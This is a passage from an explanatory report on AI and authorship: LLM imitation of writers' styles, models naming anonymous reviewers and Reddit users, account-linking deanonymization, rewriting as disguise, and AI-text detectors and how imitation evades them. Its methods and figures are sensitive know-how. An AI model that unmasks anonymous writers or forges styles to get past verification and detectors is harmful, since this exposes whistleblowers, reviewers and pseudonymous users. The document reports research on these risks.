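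The judge in this test was the same model that wrote the imitations. If Opus 5.5 gets somebody's style wrong, it will put the error into the imitation and then treat it as a sign of that person's writing. A comment could therefore pass this test and still seem nothing like the person to the forum's regulars. Desai and colleagues point out that they measured attribution by a model, not by human readers. Still, the experiment shows that keeping old messages private is not a complete defence for people who have written a great deal in public. The clerk's manager is probably safer from this kind of imitation if she has published little.

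### What a match is worth against an impostor

Gupta and Ishihara don't report how many genuine or strangers' texts fell below their threshold, so the clerk has to reuse the illustrative match rates from the earlier example, 90% for genuine texts and 5% for strangers' texts. With those rates, a match had a likelihood ratio of 18 against a stranger. Against an impostor whose imitations pass 32.5% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, the ratio is 90 divided by 32.5, or about 2.8.

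If the clerk started at even odds, a match would raise the probability that the manager wrote the email to only about 73%, compared with 95% when the alternative is a stranger. Passing more genuine emails would barely raise the lower figure. Even if the tool passed all of them, the ratio would be 100 divided by 32.5, or 3.1, which gives a probability of about 75%.

The table repeats the calculation for other rivals. The ratio favours the manager for a match and the rival for a mismatch.

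| Who else might have written it | Share that pass | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (illustrative) | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, imitating | 2.5% | 36 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, imitating | 32.5% | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The best attack by Alperin and colleagues | 78% | 1.2 | 2.2 |

A match looks like stronger evidence that the manager wrote the text if the alternative is a clumsy imitator rather than a stranger, because the imitator's writing is even less like the manager's. But the clerk can't know which kind of impostor she faces. She also has to be sure that the tool measures style. If it accepted about 96% of imitations, as Wang and colleagues' software did with emails, a match would be almost no evidence.

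In practice, usually only some of the people who might have faked the email would use a good imitator. If one in ten would use one as good as Gemini and the rest would write in their own way, 7.75% of the fakes would pass, and the ratio for a match would be 11.6. If half would use one, the ratio would be 4.8. One in ten may be about right for a mass-produced scam. Half is probably too low for a request to move money that mentions a real supplier and is written in the manager's usual tone, because a stranger would hardly have known what to write.

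The mismatch results are more reliable, and a mismatch is a good reason for the clerk to stop a payment. But they assume that the manager writes her own emails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she lets a language model draft half of them, and the software rejects 90% of those drafts because they sound like a machine. Half of her genuine emails will then fail. Against the Gemini impostor, the ratio for a mismatch drops from 6.8 to about 1.4, and the ratio for a match drops from 2.8 to about 1.5, so both results provide almost no evidence about whether an email is genuine. Adding some of the manager's AI-assisted emails to the known samples, and calibrating on writers who use AI as she does, might partly correct this.

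## Naming an unknown writer from the text alone

A company trying to find out who wrote a hostile anonymous review of it must consider almost anyone, whereas the clerk with the doubtful payment request had only one name to test. Researchers call this search among many possible writers authorship attribution. It is much harder than verification because chance matches add up. The invented test that wrongly matched 5% of strangers would wrongly match about 50,000 people in a million.

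Older software simplified the task by choosing from a list of candidates, and it needed writing samples from each of them. *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports that such programs can pick the right one of 50 authors more than 90% of the time if they have a few thousand words to learn from. With 100,000 candidates, a program that Narayanan and colleagues tested in 2012 was right 25% of the time. A program that must choose from the list will name the wrong person if the real writer is not on it.

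The newest language models can name a writer without being given a list of candidates or writing samples, because their training data already contains a great deal of public writing with the authors' names or usernames attached. Training leaves traces of many of these people's subjects and styles in the model's weights, the internal settings that determine its output.

### One text, no list and no samples

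Desai and colleagues tested how often those traces are enough to identify someone. They gave a model without web access a single text and asked it to name the author, list its evidence and state its confidence. A model can memorise a published text together with its byline, so they used 18,677 texts that had never been public or had first appeared after 22 September 2026.

Most of these texts were peer reviews, the anonymous reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. The largest set came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), for which 3,342 people wrote 15,136 reviews. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had co-chaired the conference programme, and he ran the tests on these reviews by himself so that none of his colleagues saw them.

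The table shows how often four models named the right person. With no list to choose from, guessing would score close to zero.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
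| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, never scored above 8%. The best model, Fable 5.2, is also the newest. Anthropic released it less than two months after Opus 5.5, and it recognised nearly twice as many Reddit commenters.

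The rows differ in difficulty. For research papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. Pangram, the AI-text detector, judged about half of the journal reviews to be machine-written, and excluding those reviews raises Fable 5.2's score from 21% to 39%. The ICML reviews favour the models because machine-learning researchers publish a lot and most of their work is online. Fable 5.2 scored 78% on reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, which often come from prominent experts.

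A disgruntled author who wanted to unmask an ICML reviewer could narrow the search to the conference's published list of reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on that list along with each of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so Fable 5.2 identified the writers of about nine in ten reviews by listed reviewers.

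The Reddit comments came from 32 forums and were all at least 200 words long, so the models had more text to work from than most comments provide. Accuracy varied widely between forums. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions.

### Who the models recognise

A model's success at naming a writer depends mainly on how much it learned about that writer in training. Developers don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues used public activity as a rough guide. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 2% of the Reddit comments by people who had not posted in the same forum over a recent 12-month period, 13% of those by people with up to 50 posts there, and 69% of those by people with more than 500. It correctly attributed 4% of the stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a site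 where readers rate books, and all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

A model's own estimate of how familiar a writer was predicted successful identification better than any public measure. Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it did not recognize. A writer can ask a model the same question about her own name to get a rough idea of how easily it could identify her from her text.

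Being unfamiliar to a model does not protect a writer permanently, though. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as it could, its accuracy on accounts it rated "a little familiar" rose from 8% to 44%. That group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. On unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose from zero to about 8%, and only at the highest reasoning setting.

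Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Length may not be the whole reason, because established authors may also publish longer pieces.

AI can identify a well-known writer from a short passage. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the technology writer Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word passages of her writing, and it named her every time. It could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but that is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the training data.

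People who test a model on their own writing should also make sure it can't see who they are. In an early run, Desai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text that person had written. They ran nearly all their authorship tests through channels that don't give the model such details.

### Style or subject matter

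These scores don't show that style alone can identify a writer, because the content of a text also provides clues. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a review in *Nature Sustainability*, and its explanation included both kinds of clue. It cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's point about income and happiness over the long run, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. By its account, the specialist point narrowed the field to a few people and the language ruled out most of them. The explanation may not describe how the model actually reached its answer, but a careful human investigator could have used the same clues.

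Clues other than style can also identify a writer, such as a reviewer telling authors to cite the reviewer's own papers. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained a self-citation, but Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest.

A model might also name a paper's author by knowing who works on the subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers in the field. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. Subject matter probably accounts for most of the success on papers.

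Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer of a paper 28% of the time when it had the review, but 2% of the time when it had just the paper's title and abstract. Most of the identifying information must therefore be in the review, but that includes the reviewer's opinions, technical arguments and favourite references as well as the wording. None of these experiments removed the content and kept the style, so they can't show how often the model could identify a reviewer from style alone.

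### Linking accounts by what people reveal

The content of people's writing can identify them even when style plays little part. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched whole accounts, each with many posts, to other accounts or to real names.

The method has four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model summarises what each person's posts reveal, such as a job, a city or a hobby. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as the style embeddings used in verification represent style, and finds the candidates whose lists are closest. A more capable model compares the best candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards those with low scores.

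Two percentages describe the results. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of matchable people whom the system matches correctly. Discarding more doubtful matches usually raises precision and lowers recall.

In the main test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on Hacker News, and the researchers first used software to remove the links and names. At 99% precision, the method found 45% of them. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly probably reveal more about themselves than people who are hiding, so the method would find a smaller share of people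 who are hiding.

Another test found that people become easier to identify as they disclose more small details. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit activity into two artificial accounts, one with posts from a general film forum and the other with posts from smaller ones. They then tried to match the accounts using only the films people discussed and their opinions of them. At 90% precision, the method matched the accounts of 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

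### Rewriting as a disguise

The closest thing to a test of style is to change a text's wording but keep its content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make their authors harder to identify without changing the meaning, then asked models again who had written them. The table shows Opus 5.5's accuracy before and after rewriting, averaged over two rewrites of each text.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of correct answers lost |
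|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 38% |
| Published journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 29% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 10% |

Wording seems to matter a great deal in the private reviews and very little in research papers, which fits the finding that a paper's subject reveals much about who wrote it. The last column only roughly measures how much style contributes, because a rewrite can drop a telling detail or preserve the way a writer builds an argument.

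Rewriting gives writers only partial protection, and it protects the most recognisable writers least. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 32 of 34 stories by authors it rated very familiar, and of 27 or 28 after rewriting. Desai and colleagues did not test the rewrites on Fable 5.2, which is better at naming authors, so rewriting may protect people less against the strongest current model than the table suggests.

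Wang's dissertation is much more hopeful for writers who want to stay anonymous. Simply asking a language model to rewrite a text reduced the accuracy of older attribution software almost to chance. Small models with 8 or 9 billion weights did this better than the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small model can also run on the writer's own computer, so she doesn't have to send a sensitive text to a company.

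The two results are compatible because the software in Wang's experiments learned each candidate's style from samples, while the newest models also use subject matter and information about the person. A whistleblower who checked her rewritten text with the older kind of software could conclude that she was safe and still be recognisable from the facts she describes.

Texts written entirely by AI may make the person behind them harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in only 3.5% of the 770 journal reviews that Pangram classified as AI-written. The model may have been unable to identify some of those reviewers even from their own writing, and an AI-written review may contain little of the reviewer's own judgement.

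### How to read a stated confidence

A model that names the writer of an anonymous text can easily name the wrong person. The models in Desai and colleagues' experiments gave a confidence level with each answer, which helps if the reader knows how often that model is right at each level.

On the newly published texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those named the right person. Its overall accuracy was 27%, so the answers with lower confidence were right only about 7% of the time. The 87% is an average over all answers at 25% confidence or above, so an answer at exactly 25% is probably less reliable.

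Accuracy at a given stated confidence varies between models. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 25%, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right a little over half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated at least 25% confidence in 72% of its answers and was right in 7% of those.

Confident answers can also be less reliable when fewer of the writers are recognisable. Fable 5.2 confidently named the right writer for about 22% of the texts and the wrong one for about 3%. If it read posts from a group in which only a tenth as many people were recognisable, and its confident mistakes stayed as common, it would confidently name the right writer for only about 2% of the posts, and most of its confident answers would be wrong. Its mistakes might also become rarer, but that is not a safe assumption.

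Lermen and colleagues express the problem as a formula. In simplified notation,

precision = m·t / (m·t + m·w + (1 − m)·f)

Here m is the share of the people searched for who have a match in the pool. Of those people, the system names a share t correctly and a share w wrongly. Of the people with no match, it names somebody anyway for a share f. When m is small, even rare false alarms can far outnumber the correct matches.

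The usual remedy is to accept only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. By their formula, the method would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the 9% is an extrapolation well beyond what their data can confirm.

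Asking a model the same question repeatedly has limited value because it doesn't expose mistakes the model makes consistently. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment. It gave the same answer every time for a third of the comments, and 77% of those answers were right.

When a model names the writer of a text, that is a reason to look for other evidence, such as who knew or could have learned the facts in it. A match from stylometric software is weaker support than it seems, because the model may have relied on the same habits of wording. Someone might also have imitated the named person well enough to mislead the model, as Opus 5.5's own imitations of Reddit users sometimes did.

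### Reviewers, whistleblowers and pseudonymous users

Anonymous peer review is probably the institution most exposed to this kind of identification. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes Piper's view that it will not survive, because few people are qualified to review any given paper and small habits of style are enough to tell them apart. Weinberg doubts that many more reviewers will choose to sign their reports, since signing is usually a privilege of senior academics, or that universities will be content to rely on authors' restraint.

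A reader who commented on Weinberg's post was less worried. The reader argued that reviewers in philosophy can often work out who wrote a paper, and that blind review already depends partly on their choosing not to. But this argument only covers reviewers identifying authors. An author whose paper has just been rejected has a stronger motive to identify the reviewer, and a junior reviewer has more to lose.

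Whistleblowers risk being identified by their employers from their writing. Wang describes how Machine Zone, a Californian games company, sued the anonymous writer of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to help identify the writer, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Wang points out that the company could have tried to identify the writer without Glassdoor's help, by comparing the review with its employees' reports and emails.

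A general-purpose model is unlikely to recognise the writing of an employee who has published nothing. Identification is more likely in a leak investigation, where her employer has a short list of suspects and plenty of their writing. None of these experiments tested a model on office staff, so there is no error rate to justify dismissing someone on a model's answer.

In the Reddit results, Fable 5.2 found usernames, not the people behind them. The immediate danger is to someone who posts about something sensitive from a second account, because a model might link it to her main one. Lermen and colleagues' method could then help to connect the main account to a real name. In a separate test, they gave edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users' activity to an AI agent with web search. It correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.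 Most pseudonymous users used to be protected because nobody would spend hours identifying them.

AI companies could make their models more often refuse requests to identify a writer. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 declined to name the author of 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's direct programming interface and 323 through Claude Code. When they examined the refusals more closely, the most common reason was the harm of naming the wrong person, not privacy. Refusals would be less effective against Lermen and colleagues' method, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites also limit automated collection and bulk downloads of users' posts.

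Writers can do little about what they have already published. Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models learned from them, but it may keep some posts out of future training data and away from people who collect posts later, though copies often survive elsewhere. People who need anonymity have more control over new writing. They can leave out details that few other people would know and avoid discussing the same combination of subjects under two names.

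## Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the words

Some of the results so far depended on software that judges whether a machine wrote a text. For example, Desai and colleagues used Pangram to set aside AI-written journal reviews, so any mistakes Pangram made carried over into their figures. Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable the words are, while others, including Pangram, learn from examples of human and machine writing. The newest general-purpose language models can also judge whether a text is AI-written when asked.

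### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so other language models also tend to assign its text a high probability. Early detectors relied on this. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I'm going to take my dog for a". A model gives "walk" or "run" a high probability and "harbinger" a very low one. A detector can combine the probabilities of all the words in a text into a measure called perplexity, which is low when the words are predictable.

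People write predictable sentences too, especially in formal or formulaic documents. Aerts, who writes for a company that sells a different kind of detector, points out that perplexity tests are notorious for labeling the Declaration of Independence as machine-written. The Declaration appears so often in training data that models can easily predict every word.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, partly gets round this by comparing a text with altered copies of itself. Another model makes many copies, each with a few words or phrases replaced, and the detector computes

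d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Here x is the text, p(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole text, each x′ is an altered copy, and d is the average drop in log probability from the text to its copies. A model's own wording is usually close to the most probable wording, so most changes make the text less probable and d is large. People don't choose words to suit a model's probabilities, so changing their wording lowers the probability less and d is smaller. Suppose a machine text has a log probability of −300 and its copies average −330, while a human text has −400 and its copies average −405. Then d is 30 for the machine text and 5 for the human text, and the detector flags the machine text because its d is larger.

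Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two language models. It divides the text's perplexity under one model by the perplexity expected if the other model had chosen the words. Neither method needs training on examples of AI writing, but both usually have to use probabilities from a model other than the one that wrote the text. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025) tested seven published detectors, including Binoculars and a faster version of DetectGPT, on unfamiliar subjects and models. The detectors performed poorly when few false positives were allowed.

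### Training software on examples

A classifier learns to tell human and machine writing apart by training on labelled texts. For each human text, Pangram has a language model write another text with the same length, tone and topic, and trains its software on the pairs. Because both texts in a pair have the same topic, the classifier has to learn differences in how they are written. Aerts compares the result to a map on which similar styles lie close together, much like the style embeddings used to verify authorship. Glickenhaus and colleagues describe the current version, Pangram 4, in a technical report published in July 2026. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the company also has models edit parts of human texts, so that the classifier learns to recognise texts that mix human and machine writing.

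The percentage that an AI detector reports is easy to misread. According to Pangram, its software scores a document in segments, and 30% on a ten-page paper means that about three pages have patterns typical of a language model. It does not mean a 30% chance that a machine wrote the paper, and it does not measure the true share of machine writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes this distinction about Pangram's percentages, which nobody has checked against how the text was produced.

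A classifier can be slow to recognise models released after its training. Aerts argues that new models inherit much of their predecessors' style and so fall in the same regions of the map. But when Pangram released version 3.3, it admitted that some text by the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had passed as human in the preceding weeks. A "human" verdict is therefore less reliable soon after a new model comes out.

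### Asking a general model

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published that was under suspicion, and critics mocked the magazine as naive. Earlier research supported the critics. When Desai and colleagues ran 72 language models on the same 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 55% accurate at judging whether a person or a machine wrote the words. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94%. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks were almost always better at this too.

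Desai and colleagues used much the same procedure as for naming human writers, but asked each model to estimate how much of the wording and how much of the ideas came from AI. The two estimates can differ because a person can put a model's ideas into her own words or have a model write up hers. In one example, a person had retold an AI-generated fable about a lantern and a firefly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI because of the stock plot and stated moral, and the words to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

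Unlike a percentage alone, these explanations give a teacher something to check, but they can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because a date in it came before language models existed. When it used this argument on human writing that AI had reworked, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. But changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered almost none of its verdicts, so the date was probably not the real reason for most of them.

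### Current accuracy

The full comparison by Desai and colleagues covers 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of the 9,687 English texts that Desai and colleagues trusted to be human-written, Carbon flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none.

Errors this rare are hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 3,200 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 9,687. The count also excludes texts in other languages and web pages that might contain machine translation, both of which are common in real use.

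The table shows how often several detectors correctly identified who wrote the words in the 860-document sample, broken down by where the ideas and the words came from.

| Detector | Person's ideas and words | AI's ideas, person's words | AI's ideas and words | Person's ideas, AI's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
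| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 98.7% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 85.6% | 56.0% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.0% | 96.5% | – |

The choice of model matters a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged about one in seven texts written entirely by people, so a teacher who relies on whichever chatbot is at hand could do real harm.

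One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram, another helped write the company's technical report, and Pangram gave the project free credits. But their main finding, that rival products have caught up with Pangram, often at a lower price, goes against the company's interests. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?* on 30 September 2026. The study used private writing samples, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

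In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an earlier audit independent of the detector companies, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open classifier, RoBERTa, on 1,992 passages, from news and novels to résumés and restaurant reviews. The AI passages came from four models of that time. The researchers adjusted each detector to keep false positives under a cap of 0.5%, then compared how much AI text each one still caught. Only Pangram met the cap without missing much. They judged RoBERTa unsuitable for high-stakes use.

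Pangram itself reports even lower error rates. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human ones, or about one in 24,000. Desai and colleagues measured a miss rate about nine times higher for version 4.1, on a harder or at least different mixture of texts. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, adds that the headline figures apply to long English prose in complete sentences. In Pangram's own tests, the detector missed 5.3% of AI text in Urdu.

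### Naming the model behind a text

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell which company's model had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five language models to name the source without giving them a list of candidates.

| Detector | Right company, texts by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI models | Right company, texts by the other eight companies' models | Exact model, all texts |
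|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% |

The best detectors recognised writing by the three big companies' models almost perfectly but rarely identified the exact model, usually naming an older one by the same company. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its training data probably included much more writing by the older models.

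The detectors' explanations give similar descriptions of each company's style. GPT models hedge their claims, leave gaps where they lack facts and omit the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models overuse adjectives, mix curly and straight quotation marks, and invent named sources in news articles. A few minutes of editing would remove some of these habits, and Desai and colleagues tested only unedited texts.

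Fable 5.2 attributed almost all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, although it had usually recognised Moonshot's two previous models. One explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, which also passes on some of the stronger model's style. Anthropic has accused both companies of doing this. Misattributing such a text could lead an investigator to ask Anthropic for records of something another company's model wrote.

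### Short texts and selected passages

Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well on passages of under 50 words, whereas GPTZero and Originality.ai did not. Pangram's maker nevertheless advises customers not to screen single sentences, short lists, mathematics or very formulaic writing such as instruction manuals. A 40-word request to change bank details is close to these limits. Many genuine business emails also now begin as AI drafts, so even a correct result would do little to help the clerk judge whether the request was fraudulent.

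Testing only part of a longer text can also mislead. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI because Pangram scored a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI. Pangram scored the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as 100% human, and it also gave "human" verdicts when he split the flagged passage into smaller pieces. Nobody else can confirm his statement that he never uses AI to write or edit, but Pangram gave contradictory verdicts on the same words.

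Picking out the most suspicious passage makes a false alarm more likely. An essay of about 4,800 words contains 16 passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of such passages, and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 15% chance of flagging at least one of the 16. A fair test uses the whole text, or a passage chosen before anyone runs the software.

### Human writing that AI has edited

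If someone writes a draft and has a model shorten it, correct the grammar or translate it, the detector's answer depends on how AI text is defined. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the edits pass a threshold. The last column of the accuracy table has no figure for Pangram because the two definitions give the same text different labels.

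*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to classify a person's text that AI has lightly edited, and argues that the resulting rates can't be compared as ordinary errors. Passing the text is a missed detection if it counts as AI writing, while flagging it is a false accusation if it counts as a person's writing with some help. An advertised accuracy figure means little until the seller explains which definition it uses.

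Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, reports how the AI detector Pangram scored two opinion pieces from August 2026. An economist's essay in the *Financial Times* scored above 70%, and a mathematician's article in the *San Francisco Standard* scored 33%. The economist had used AI to shorten his essay, and the mathematician had used it to edit her article. The *Financial Times* forbids AI in the writing process, but the *Standard* allows help with writing if a human stands behind the article. Pangram correctly found signs of AI in both pieces, but whether either author had done anything wrong depended on the newspapers' rules.

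Ronacher thinks Pangram has a low false-positive rate, but he notes that people who write with a model's help often get a score of 100% AI for work they regard as their own. Translation creates a similar problem. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram's documentation excludes AI translations and reference lists from the detector's scope. A scholar who writes in French and publishes a machine translation decides what the text says, although a model produces nearly all the English words.

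### Writers working in a second language

Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them as AI-written. Detectors of that period relied heavily on how predictable a text was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still cites the figure as evidence against today's software, although the products tested are more than three years old.

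Later evidence, though thin, suggests that the best detectors do much better. Pangram says that version 3.3 improved on tests of second-language writing, but it did not have an outsider check the claim. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a blogger's informal test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from the *Pan African Review*, all published before 2024. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of such articles would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 150, and some of the articles may have been in Pangram's training data.

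People who write for a policy journal are also more practised than students sitting a language exam. The near-zero rate that Desai and colleagues found is an average over many kinds of writer, so the rate could be higher for a small group. A school can check this by running the detector on essays that its second-language students wrote under supervision.

### Imitation and unfamiliar styles

Detectors do worse when a model is asked to write like a particular person. The research group Epoch AI collected 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. It gave three models five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, the models also wrote on the same topics from a simple request. Each passage was about 500 words long, and Epoch AI used the detector versions available in June 2026, before Pangram 4 came out.

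| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly every plain AI passage, but each missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientists. Originality.ai also flagged 10% of the human fiction as AI. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%. GPTZero did about as well as Pangram, although Epoch AI describes it as relying on predictability. Desai and colleagues class it as a trained classifier, so it may combine both methods.

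Further training makes imitations much harder to catch, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found with models trained on an author's books.

In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in the styles of 55 named authors, and the median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. But the detector was already unreliable, since it gave 269 of the original answers a score below 20%. The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, some reused phrases from the author's own work, and nobody checked whether they kept the meaning. They also did not compare these rewrites with ones that imitated no particular author, so rewriting alone could have caused the drop.

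Imitations of some authors stayed easy to detect. The detector's average scores remained above 50% for six authors, including Maria Popova and Fareed Zakaria, who mostly write explanatory prose. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may treat measured, explanatory writing as machine-like no matter who writes it. If so, it could also wrongly flag these authors' real work, but Ameen and colleagues did not test that.

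Detectors have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of writing even when the machine isn't imitating a particular author. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, found that detectors kept missing machine text in registers far from their training examples, even after retraining.

In Epoch AI's test, an AI flag from Pangram was much stronger evidence than a "human" verdict, because Pangram flagged none of the human passages. It gave a "human" verdict to all of them, but also to about 6% of the imitations, so that verdict was about 16 times as probable for real writing as for an imitation. For scientific writing, the ratio was only between four and eight, depending on how many of the missed imitations Pangram had called "mixed". Neither verdict helps detect a forger who writes the message without AI.

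### A mathematical limit on detection

Detection could become harder as models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. It is 1/2 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of writing differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all those containing the word "testament", an AI text and a human text each have some chance of belonging to the set. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all sets. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

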